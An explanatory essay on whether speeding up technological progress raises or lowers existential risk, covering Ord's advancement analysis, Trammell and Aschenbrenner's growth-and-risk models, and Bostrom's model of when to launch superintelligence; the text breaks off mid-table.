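Whether it helps depends on what ends humanity. If the Sun or an asteroid does so on a fixed date, bringing progress forward by a year gives people an extra year at the quality of life they will have reached by then. If humanity dies of something it invents, that invention also arrives a year earlier, and humanity loses, on balance, a year like the present one. Either way, bringing progress forward by a year changes the total value of a long future very little.

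### Value as an area under a curve

Bostrom's trade-off gave every year of the future the same value. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord lets the value vary. He plots v(t), the value humanity produces per year, against time. The area under the curve from now until humanity ends is the value of the whole future.

A classical utilitarian would take the height to be total happiness minus suffering, but others could include knowledge, art or equality. Ord assumes only that value can be added up and that each part of it belongs to a particular time. This rules out a few views, such as that what matters is the average welfare of everyone who will ever live. Ord also rejects pure time preference, so value in a distant year counts as much as the same value today.

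An *advancement* shifts the curve to the left by a small amount of time, δt. With a one-year advancement, science, wealth, institutions and moral attitudes all move a year ahead and stay there, so people in 2030 live as they would otherwise have lived in 2031. No real policy moves everything equally, but the idea helps isolate the question of whether progress in general is worth speeding up. Ord thinks a one-year advancement might take an effort comparable to everyone alive working for a year, and that realistic projects would gain days.

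### Two kinds of ending

The table shows what happens if progress jumps a century ahead in a hypothetical future only five centuries long. Without the jump, the present century is worth 1 unit and the last is worth 10. The example assumes that a sixth century, had there been one, would also have been worth 10.

| | 1st century | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 24 |
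| A century ahead, same end date | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 33 |
| A century ahead, end comes a century sooner | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 23 |

Ord's general proof works in the same way. Call the first slice of the original curve, of width δt, A. Call the rest of it, up to the end, B. Call the slice just after the end, which humanity would never have reached, C. The original future is worth A + B. If the end date is fixed, an advancement skips A and adds C, so the future is worth B + C and the gain is

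C − A ≈ (v_end − v_now) × δt

Here v_now is the value per year today and v_end is the value per year at the end. If v_end is ten times v_now, a one-year advancement is worth nine years at today's value, and a one-day advancement nine days. The formula assumes that value is constant within each slice, which is accurate to within 5 per cent for a one-year advancement as long as value changes by less than 5 per cent a year.

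If the end moves forward along with everything else, people skip A and never get C. Only B is left, so the change is

−A ≈ −v_now × δt

In the example, bringing progress forward by one year now means losing one year like the present one, and the height of the curve at the end no longer affects the result.

This result is surprising because almost everyone is better off. In the table, people in the first four centuries gain 9 units in total, but the fifth century loses 10. Ord compares it to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, which gets the listener to the best songs sooner but means hearing one song fewer. The loss becomes a gain only if the present is worse than nothing, which some people believe because of the suffering of animals on factory farms.

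The last two rows of the table are identical for the first four centuries, so nobody living then could tell from the historical record which of the two futures they were in. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord accepts that progress has made people's lives longer, freer and more prosperous, but argues that this evidence cannot show whether progress has also brought forward humanity's end.

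### Why the length of the future hardly matters

Both formulas depend only on short stretches at the two ends of the curve, so a one-year advancement in the example gains the value of nine present years or loses the value of one, whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion.

Reducing existential risk, unlike advancing progress, changes the chance of getting all of the future's value. Suppose the future would last a million years at an average of ten times today's value. Raising humanity's chance of surviving the present dangers from 80 to 81 per cent would then be worth 100,000 years at today's value, compared with at most nine for the advancement. Ord calculates that, with a million-year future, a one-year advancement is about as good as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, and he thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

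This agrees with Bostrom's conclusion, and Thorstad's objection also applies. If the risk of extinction stays at 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect only about 500 more years, and bringing progress forward by a year is roughly as good as a 0.2 per cent improvement in survival.

The comparison can also depend on how value grows over time. If value grew by 2 per cent a year until a fixed end date, advancing progress by one year would add about 2 per cent to the value of the entire future, more than most efforts to reduce existential risk would add. Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for so long. If it instead grew with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread through space at a steady speed, a one-year advancement would add about four millionths of the value of a million-year future.

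The value of each year might also fall at the end, as the stars burn out. If the last years were worse than the present, permanently moving progress forward by a year would do harm even with a fixed end date, because people would lose a year like this one and gain an extra year of decline. Staying a year ahead only until the peak would be better, and is closer to what Bostrom had in mind in 2003 when he estimated how much is lost by reaching the stars late.

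### Going faster for ever

An advancement puts humanity a fixed number of years ahead, while a permanent *speed-up* keeps increasing the lead. If progress became 1 per cent faster for ever, people would be about one year ahead after a century and ten years after a millennium.

Let s be the new speed relative to the old one, T the length of the future and v_avg its average value per year. Ord's approximations are

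- fixed end date: gain ≈ (v_end − v_avg) × (1 − 1/s) × T
- end moves with progress: loss ≈ v_avg × (1 − 1/s) × T

Suppose value climbs steadily from 1 to 10 over 1,000 years, averaging 5.5. A 1 per cent speed-up gains about 45 years of value at the present level if the end date is fixed, and loses about 54 if the end comes proportionally sooner. Over 10,000 years, both figures would be ten times as large. Speed-ups therefore matter far more than advancements in a long future, whether they add value or reduce it.

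Ord doubts that many real events are speed-ups in this sense. Agriculture made later progress much faster, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world. If one group had not taken it up, another probably would have, so the first farmers only brought it forward, which makes their achievement an advancement. Historians disagree about whether the industrial revolution would have happened without the particular circumstances that started it. Ord's most plausible example of a speed-up is the phonetic alphabet, which arose only once.

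Someone who prevents extinction can pass the same test more easily, because extinction is permanent, whereas someone else can still make a missed invention later.

### How likely does a fixed end have to be?

In the Forethought essay, Ord lists the death of the Sun, asteroids and supervolcanoes as endings whose dates progress would not change. He says progress might bring forward others, such as nuclear war, exhausted resources, and a civilisation that sinks under its own bureaucracy or decadence. He says that anyone who wants to show that faster progress is good has to address whether it would also bring forward humanity's end, a question economists and historians rarely mention. He does not argue that progress is bad or estimate which kind of ending is more likely.

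Ord blames two habits in economics that can make an advancement look good even though humanity loses by it. Many models let progress continue forever, so each generation can enjoy what the next would have had, and no last generation goes without. Ord compares this to a Ponzi scheme. Other models use a pure time preference, which makes the years lost at the end count for almost nothing.

The two formulas give a simple rule for someone who is unsure. If p is the probability that the end date is fixed, the expected gain from an advancement is

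(p × v_end − v_now) × δt

Bringing progress forward has positive expected value when p, the probability that the date of humanity's end is fixed, is greater than v_now / v_end, the value of a year now divided by the value of a year at the end. If the final years are ten times as good as the present, any probability above 10 per cent is enough. Ord considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress. On the total view, the necessary probability could be tiny, at about one in 10 trillion with Bostrom's lower estimate of 10^23 people living around other stars.

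The rule assumes that hurrying does not change the chance of either ending, and a very small change would be enough to make it fail. In the million-year example, advancing progress by one year gains nine present years, but raising the chance of early extinction by one in a million would lose ten.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a Substack reply to Ord, defends speeding up progress by asking which possible futures contain the most value. Civilisations that destroy themselves have probably spread little, governed themselves badly and ended early, so most value should lie in futures whose end is fixed by outside causes. If the two kinds of future are equally likely, people should act as if theirs has a fixed end and speed up. The writer accepts that speeding up would be the wrong bet if self-inflicted endings were 15 times as likely and futures with a fixed end only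 ten times as valuable.

An advancement's gain depends on the value per year at the end, and its loss depends on the value per year today, so total value is the wrong thing to compare. At odds of 15 to 1 against a fixed end date, an advancement is worthwhile if the final years are more than 16 times as good as the present. The writer also concedes that people who hurry tend to be careless, which makes a self-inflicted ending more likely, and this concession weakens the case for speed more than the first.

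### Spending less time in danger

In the simple model with a moving end, humanity is assumed to die at a certain stage of development, so reaching that stage sooner only shortens the future. This assumption does not hold for state risks such as nuclear war. If later institutions or technology would end the danger, getting them a year earlier removes a year in which war could break out.

Suppose this danger has a probability r of ending humanity in any given year. Avoiding one year of it is worth about r times the value of the rest of the future, but the advancement loses one year at today's value. If the rest of the future is worth 10 million present years, the advancement does more good than harm as long as r is above one in 10 million. Ord grants that skipping some risk in this way could make an advancement worthwhile even if all later dangers also came sooner.

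This seems the best reply to him, because its benefit grows with the length of the future. It does not apply to transition risks such as building superintelligence, which would be just as great if the transition came a year earlier, or greater if people had less time to prepare. In the essay behind Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses a growth model to argue that people value their lives more as they become richer, and so spend more on safety.

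### Protection from natural disasters

Progress could also lengthen humanity's future by protecting people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ord answers that natural extinction risk is already very low.

In 2019, Toby Ord, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall estimated an upper limit on the natural risk of human extinction from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−200,000μ). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, that chance would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be 10 per cent, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Using the roughly two million years for which the genus *Homo* has existed, they put the likely limit at about 1 in 870,000 a year. Only a species that has survived can make this calculation,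 which might bias the result, but they found that this was unlikely to change the limits much.

Even when natural risk is low, avoiding a year of it can be worth more than the one present year lost by an advancement that brings the end forward. Ord estimates the risk at one in a million a year. At that rate, if the rest of the future were worth 10 million present years, avoiding one year of risk would be worth ten present years.

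Man-made risk is a bigger problem for this reply. Ord puts total existential risk this century at one in six, which averages about 0.18 per cent a year, some 1,800 times the natural rate, and technology creates most of it. A general burst of progress that added one in a million to that risk would cancel the benefit of getting protection a year earlier. Asteroid searches are also cheap enough to fund without speeding up anything else.

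### Progress compared with standing still

Ord compares progress at its expected pace with the same progress happening a little earlier. He says his argument doesn't settle whether progress is better than stagnation, and that progress may need defending if it could easily stop.

Five centuries at the present level would be worth 5 units in the table, compared with 23 units for the future that progress cuts short. Stagnation would be worth more if humanity survived for more than 23 centuries. Humanity might not last that long, because a society that stopped developing would still face its existing state risks. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, it would last 1,000 years on average, which is worth 10 units.

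This is a good reason not to let progress stop, but it does not show that progress should be faster. Some advocates claim that societies need steady growth to remain stable, perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year. Ord finds this plausible, but points out that it would justify raising growth from 2 per cent and might not justify raising it from 5 per cent. In a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh assumed that progress is good and asked whether institutions can steer it towards resilience. Ord does not assume that progress is good, but he too thinks the case for advancing particular kinds of progress may be stronger than the case for advancing all of them.

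## Can faster growth lower the total risk of catastrophe?

Faster growth lowers the total risk if most of the danger comes from technologies that already exist and will stay dangerous until better ones arrive, because humanity then gets through the dangerous period sooner. If the danger comes mainly from inventing new things, faster growth leaves the total risk unchanged, or raises it if haste makes people less careful. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider both kinds of danger and conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

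Their model has changed a good deal. Aschenbrenner posted a first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), on the EA Forum, and a working paper followed in 2020. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), growth in that version depends on a rising population, the danger comes from how much the economy produces, and inventors can work on either ordinary or safety technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version, technology improves at a given rate and society chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. They also added a simpler model with no economics and a model of the danger from invention itself. The December 2025 version puts more weight on finding the safest growth rate.

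### From yearly risk to total risk

Let δ be the hazard rate, the probability per year that humanity destroys itself. Adding it up over all future years gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is

S = e^(−X)

A hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year for 200 years gives X = 0.2, so the chance of survival is 82 per cent, slightly above 80 per cent because humanity can be destroyed only once. If the hazard rate stays at 0.1 per cent for ever, X grows without limit and the chance of survival falls towards zero. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out natural disasters, so "survival" here means lasting until something natural ends humanity.

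Suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. This is pure state risk. Humanity passes through every level on its way up, and the time it spends near each one is inversely proportional to its speed there. The sum over time therefore becomes a sum over technology levels:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (speed at level A) dA

Doubling the speed at every level halves X.

For example, suppose humanity must get through three dangerous stages, each lasting 50 years at the present speed. The hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year in the first stage, 0.3 per cent in the second and 0.05 per cent in the third, and then the danger is over.

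| | X in the first 50 years | X after that | Total X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 80% |
| Double speed | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.1125 | 89% |

Faster growth halves the total risk but doubles the risk in the first 50 years, because humanity reaches the most dangerous stage sooner. People alive during those years might conclude, correctly for their own lifetimes, that growth was making the world more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner pointed out in a January 2025 talk that this reverses the usual positions, since people concerned about the next few decades would have a reason to slow growth down, while people concerned about the distant future would have a reason to speed it up.

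Stopping would be the worst choice on these assumptions, because the hazard rate would never fall. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if they stay still and will be safe only at the top. He argues that if progress had stopped in the 1920s, people would have kept burning fossil fuels with no clean replacement. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to relive the past century's nuclear stand-offs and dirty industrialisation. If the century were repeated enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

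### When safety keeps to its own timetable

Halving X is possible only if X is finite, so the argument requires the danger to fall eventually, which the simple model gives no reason to expect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, anyone who speeds it up for the sake of safety is relying on a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

The argument also requires everything that affects the danger to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve with the passing of time, however fast technology advances. With a scale factor added to make the numbers realistic, and t in centuries, it is

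hazard per century = 0.1 × A / (1 + t)²

If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, then X is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82 per cent. If it grows slightly faster, as (1 + t)^0.75, then X is 0.4 and the chance is 67 per cent. If it grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, X is infinite and humanity is certain to destroy itself.

Some people think faster growth would raise the risk from AI. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft cited an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI. If so, the extra researchers a richer world could hire would speed up unsafe AI more than safe AI.

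### Why richer societies might choose more safety

Aschenbrenner expects danger to fall mainly because he considers safety a luxury. Poor people accept risks to become richer, but once they are rich, they care less about consuming a little more and more about staying alive. Economists have described a similar pattern in pollution, which often rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford to care about clean air. They call this the environmental Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who had proposed that inequality rises and falls in the same way. In the 2024 paper's "existential risk Kuznets curve", the hazard rate also rises and then falls.

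The model has two equations:

consumption = A × x

hazard rate = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant, A is how much people could consume if they ignored safety, and x is the share of A that they choose to consume. The rest goes to safety, either directly, for example through systems that detect pandemics, or indirectly, through bans on risky forms of production. Because α is above zero, better technology is more dangerous if people consume the same share. But because β is larger than α, a society that held its consumption steady and put all its gains into safety would become safer.

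A planner chooses x to maximise welfare over time, discounting the future. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. If γ is 1.5, doubling people's consumption cuts the value of an extra unit by about 65 per cent. At first the planner gives up no consumption, and the hazard rate rises along with technology. After a certain point, giving up some consumption becomes worthwhile and the hazard rate begins to fall.

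Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with growth of 2 per cent a year, a discount rate of 2 per cent, γ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2. They start the simulation in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and set today's hazard rate at about 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now at a little under 0.2 per cent, and the chance of survival from today onwards is about 65 per cent.

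More than 90 per cent of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because the hazard rate falls so slowly, by only about 0.4 per cent a year in the long run. By the model's equations, even this slow decline would require people a century after the peak to give up about 70 per cent of what they could consume, although they would still consume about twice as much as at the peak.

Faster growth raises the chance of survival considerably if it lasts, but a one-off leap does much less. Permanently doubling the growth rate would at least halve X, raising the chance of survival from 65 to at least 81 per cent, while permanently halving the growth rate would lower it to 42 per cent or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. That is a small gain for ten years of the whole world's progress, although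 on the total view even a small gain in survival can be worth a lot.

People who expect a better future have more to lose, so a planner who foresees faster growth will spend more on safety straight away. This lowers total risk by more than shortening the time spent at each level would alone.

The result depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1 or less, people continue to value extra consumption too highly, and the hazard rate falls too slowly for humanity to survive forever. Faster growth might then shorten humanity's survival by moving it from a fairly safe level of technology to a permanently more dangerous one. Many economists' estimates put γ above 1, but they come mostly from choices about saving and work rather than the survival of the species.

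Even with γ at 1.5, a tenfold rise in potential consumption cuts the simulation's long-run hazard rate by only about 37 per cent. Thorstad pointed out that the argument for a time of perils requires risk to fall by a factor of at least 10,000. In this simulation, potential consumption would have to rise by a factor of about 10^20 to achieve that, which takes about 2,300 years at 2 per cent a year. If growth ended before then, as Murphy expects, the hazard rate would stop falling too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the illustration clear, so the simulation is not a forecast, but it shows that risk can follow a Kuznets curve and still leave humanity in danger for a very long time.

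### Dangers that come from invention

Transition risk comes from the act of invention, as when a laboratory modifies a virus. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from simple materials such as glass, metal and a source of electricity.

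Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued development will eventually produce a technology that will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world is much better governed. Governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing terrible harm, countries cannot reliably cooperate against global threats, and a few of the world's billions of people would use any weapon they could get. Bostrom's possible remedies are much stronger policing and global governance, but these could lead to a permanent tyranny.

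Drawing faster does not change how many black balls are in the urn. If each step carries a fixed risk, then taking ten steps in five years is as dangerous as taking them in 20. Trammell and Aschenbrenner capture this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. A faster pace also shortens the time each step takes, so the risk per step is proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1)

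If ζ is 1, speed has no effect on the total risk. The economist Charles Jones assumed this in a 2016 model that treats research as a game of Russian roulette. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk of each step, perhaps because researchers have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

The real world probably contains both state risk and transition risk. The December 2025 version concludes that if haste makes each step riskier, the safest growth rate can be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive" (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, a business newsletter, 2026).

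A simple formula shows how this works. Let g be the speed of progress compared with today, and suppose that

X(g) = 0.2/g + 0.05g

The term 0.2/g is the risk of living with dangerous technologies, and this risk shrinks if humanity gets past them sooner. The term 0.05g is the extra risk from haste.

| Speed g | Risk from existing dangers | Risk from haste | Total X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
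| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.425 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.425 | 65% |

Doubling today's speed is safest, and quadrupling it is no safer than leaving it unchanged. If the two coefficients were swapped, halving the speed would be safest. In general, if existing dangers contribute a and haste contributes b to the total risk at today's speed, the safest speed is √(a/b) times today's, so going faster is safer only if a is larger than b.

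A third kind of risk, which comes with each step at any speed, would not change which speed is best. If this risk added 0.5 to X in every row of the table, humanity would be in much greater danger, but doubling the speed would still be best. A high estimate of the risk from future technology is therefore a reason to slow down only if slowing down makes the steps safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a society that responds to the risk of invention by spending more on safety. With the numbers from their simulation and ζ = 2, briefly doubling the speed would double the risk per step if society didn't respond, but the risk per step falls by about a third if society responds in the best way.

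That surprising result has two weaknesses. It holds only once people have begun to give up consumption for safety, which in the simulation is about 25 years away. It also assumes that one safety measure can cover any number of experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new viruses works this way, because the same tests can catch a leak from any laboratory, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model is not a thorough study of transition risk and that other plausible models would probably give different answers.

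### Would stopping be nearly safe?

Slowing technological development only delays its dangerous steps, whereas stopping permanently avoids those that remain. Stopping is therefore the safest choice when all the risk comes from invention. 2PM claims that zero growth "is never the safe option once risk is already in the system", but this also depends on how far into the future one cares about.

In a discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, a commenter called riceissa started from Ord's estimate of a roughly 19 per cent chance of a man-made existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. Most of that risk comes from technologies that do not exist yet. Riceissa thought that between 0.3 and 4 per cent would remain without advanced AI, unforeseen inventions and some of the danger from engineered pandemics.

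Trammell replied that Ord's figure covers the whole century, including dangers that arise later. He suggested that the present hazard rate might be only about 1 per cent per century, mostly from nuclear weapons and an unstable climate. Stopping research today might lower that rate to 0.8 per cent but would not eliminate it.

These numbers are compatible, and together they support stopping more strongly than Trammell's reply suggests. A 19 per cent risk corresponds to X = 0.21. At 0.8 per cent per century, a world that stopped today would take about 2,600 years to accumulate that much risk. Stopping would become the riskier choice only after that, even if the alternative were perfectly safe from 2100 onwards. It would therefore be much safer for anyone who cares mainly about the next few centuries. But it would rule out indefinite survival, and on the total view it would probably be a disaster,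 since it would give up both the distant future and the benefits of progress.

A temporary pause adds far less risk. At 0.8 per cent per century, ten years of waiting adds less than 0.1 percentage points. The pause would lower the total risk if it reduced the danger of later steps by more than that. It would not be worthwhile if nobody used the time to make those steps safer, or if a less careful country used it to catch up.

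Another commenter, Alex HT, noted that the hazard rate might fall to zero if consumption stopped growing but safety research continued. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* also suggests that speeding up might be a mistake if humanity is still well short of a very high peak in risk. With pure state risk, a higher peak makes it more important to get past the peak quickly, if humanity is going to pass it at all. But it also makes a long wait at a safer level more attractive, especially if people use that time to find ways to lower the peak.

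*Safe Stasis Fallacy* describes the choice between advancing technology and stopping it as a trade-off between the risks of each. It warns against assuming that society will stay the same if technology does, but accepts that stopping could be safer in a particular case.

### Competition instead of poverty

Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, thinks the Kuznets curve leaves out most of the problem. In comments that another forum user quoted under Aschenbrenner's draft, he objects that the model treats the whole world as one decision-maker weighing consumption against danger. Such a world would have no nuclear arsenals, and after SARS it would have invested enough in disease surveillance and protective equipment to stop COVID-19.

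Shulman argues that even the largest country would bear only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe. Politicians care more about what happens during their own term, and each voter is a tiny share of the people affected. Countries and companies also take risks because they fear being conquered or overtaken. A rich country can fear its rivals as much as a poor one does, so growth might never make countries more careful.

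How much this weakens the argument depends on the kind of failure. Suppose society makes the trade-off properly but gives survival only a tenth of the weight it should. The equations in the 2024 paper imply that it would begin making sacrifices about 80 years later than in the simulation, and that its chance of survival would fall from 65 to about 10 per cent. Faster growth would still help, because society would become more careful as it grew richer. Permanently doubling the growth rate would raise its chance of survival to at least 30 per cent.

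If competition stops people from ever making sacrifices for safety, the hazard rate keeps rising with technology, so catastrophe is certain and faster growth brings it sooner. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have an even chance of destroying itself within about 135 years at 2 per cent growth, and within about 84 years at 4 per cent. Better coordination would help far more than faster growth whether or not people make sacrifices, and if they make none, it is the only way to avoid catastrophe.

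Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy may be far from ideal, and that slowing technology can lower the total risk if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough. They call for more research on how governments get such policy wrong. They also say their paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, because in their model faster growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

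Some supporters of acceleration leave out these conditions. *AI acceleration*, published by Faster, Please!, uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to argue that slowing AI may be "the biggest risk of all". But the paper studies a general acceleration, in which all technologies, including vaccines and AI, arrive sooner. Its results do not cover speeding up AI alone, which would bring forward AI's dangers without bringing forward all the defences against them.

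### Evidence that could decide the question

The most useful number to know would be the present state risk, the chance per year that humanity would destroy itself with the technology it already has. In the simulation, this risk is 0.1 per cent a year, but if Trammell's rough guess of 1 per cent per century is right, each year of delay adds only a tenth as much risk. Records of nuclear near-misses and laboratory accidents provide some evidence of how often things go wrong, but very little evidence of how often they would kill everyone.

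Researchers would also need to know how much the pace of work affects the accident rate. They could compare fast and slow periods in laboratories, aviation or the nuclear industry. Slowing down reduces risk by itself only if accidents per experiment rise with the pace, and in that case there is a limit to how fast the work can safely go. The results would be harder to apply to AI, where a single failure could be far larger than any accident on record.

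Present safety spending cannot show whether Aschenbrenner or Shulman is right. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the total, because it leaves out spending that also serves other purposes and the cost of regulation. Very low spending fits both Shulman's account and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, in which people give up nothing for safety until after the 2040s.

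A better test would be how spending changes as countries grow richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that data seem consistent with models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth. But spending on medicine or safer roads mostly protects the people who pay for it. Shulman's objection concerns dangers that cross borders, so the test should check whether rich countries also spend a growing share of their income on preventing pandemics and war. If they devote a growing share only to dangers they can keep out of their own territory, wealth will not produce the Kuznets curve.

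For AI, the answer depends most on how much safety researchers can achieve with extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and making its AI more capable. A delay adds state risk, but safety research done during it makes every later AI model less dangerous.

In one of Gan's scenarios, a company that goes at full speed faces a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it instead puts all its computing power into safety research for up to a year and then follows its original development path, the chance falls to 8 per cent. The company's computing power quadruples in a year, so if it starts a year late, it can follow that path with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety.

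These figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. A short delay is well worth having if the research achieves a lot, but if it achieves almost nothing, the delay only leaves the world exposed to its existing dangers for longer.

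## How much risk do people alive today have reason to accept?

If superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual work) could stop people ageing, people alive today might have reason to accept a high risk of extinction to get it. Whether they should also hurry depends on how fast the risk would fall if they waited. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models this choice. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, Bostrom finds that people should wait only eight months. The wait rises to roughly a decade if the model uses the world's actual death rate instead of the one he assumes.

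### Deaths during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen claims that slowing AI will cause deaths, and he calls the deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. This argument from opportunity cost is about losses to people alive now, so it does not depend on the total view or on humans settling space.

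Bostrom had already concluded in 2003 that people with a person-affecting view should emphasise speed, although they would still have to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of catastrophe. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76 per cent. If a year's delay reduced the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.76 percentage points, it would save more of the people alive today than died while they waited, even if superintelligence would have prevented every one of those deaths. Andreessen's claim covers only the deaths during the delay, not the lives saved by reducing the risk.

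The word "murder" is harder to defend. In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that a late cure is a forgone benefit and not a harm, since nobody would sue a scientist for retiring a year before discovering it. Another replied that stopping a surgeon at gunpoint would harm the patient, and that a government that stopped AI research by force would do the same. But a surgeon normally endangers only the patient. If the operation had a one in five chance of killing everyone in the hospital, few people would call it murder to stop the surgeon.

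### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient faces a small risk of dying each day, which adds up over time. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it brings many more years in better health. Unlike someone who refuses to play Russian roulette, a patient who refuses the surgery is still in danger. Bostrom answers the title of AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

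He takes a person-affecting view throughout and begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 per cent a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

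(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97 per cent.

The general version lets the quality of life change too. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m1 the rate after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent. The length of life makes more difference than its quality. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 to only 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent at today's quality of life, and 67 per cent if life became twice as good.

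Bostrom told a commenter that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" because of this formula, which shows only that taking the risk raises life expectancy. This higher average comes from an extreme gamble, with a 97 per cent chance of dying at once and a small chance of living for more than a millennium. The formula also compares launching now only with never launching, although launching later might be safer.

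### When to stop waiting

In the timing model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk today is p0, the risk at time t is

P(t) = p0 × e^(−rt)

where r is the continuous rate that matches the yearly cut. For a cut of 10 per cent a year, r is 0.105. If people launch at time t, their expected remaining years of life are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − P(t)) / m1

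The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second part is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years people could then expect to live (1/m1).

Waiting a little longer has one cost and two benefits, which come to the following amounts per year of waiting:

- People lose m0(1 − P)/m1 years of life expectancy, because some of them die before a launch that would have gone well.
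- They gain rP/m1 years, because the launch becomes safer.
- They gain one year of ordinary life.

With a 20 per cent risk and a 10 per cent yearly cut, the loss is 28 years and the gains add up to about 30.5, so it pays to wait. With a 15 per cent risk, the loss is about 30 years and the gains only 23, so it is time to launch. The loss and the gains are equal when the risk is

P* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

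The death rates are 1/40 and 1/1,400, so for a 10 per cent yearly cut P* is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 per cent. People should launch at once if the risk is already below that level, and otherwise wait until it falls that far, which takes

t* = ln(p0 / P*) / r

A 20 per cent risk today therefore justifies waiting eight months, and a 50 per cent risk justifies waiting 9.4 years. The table shows the results for other rates of progress.

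| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk is 5% today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | none | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
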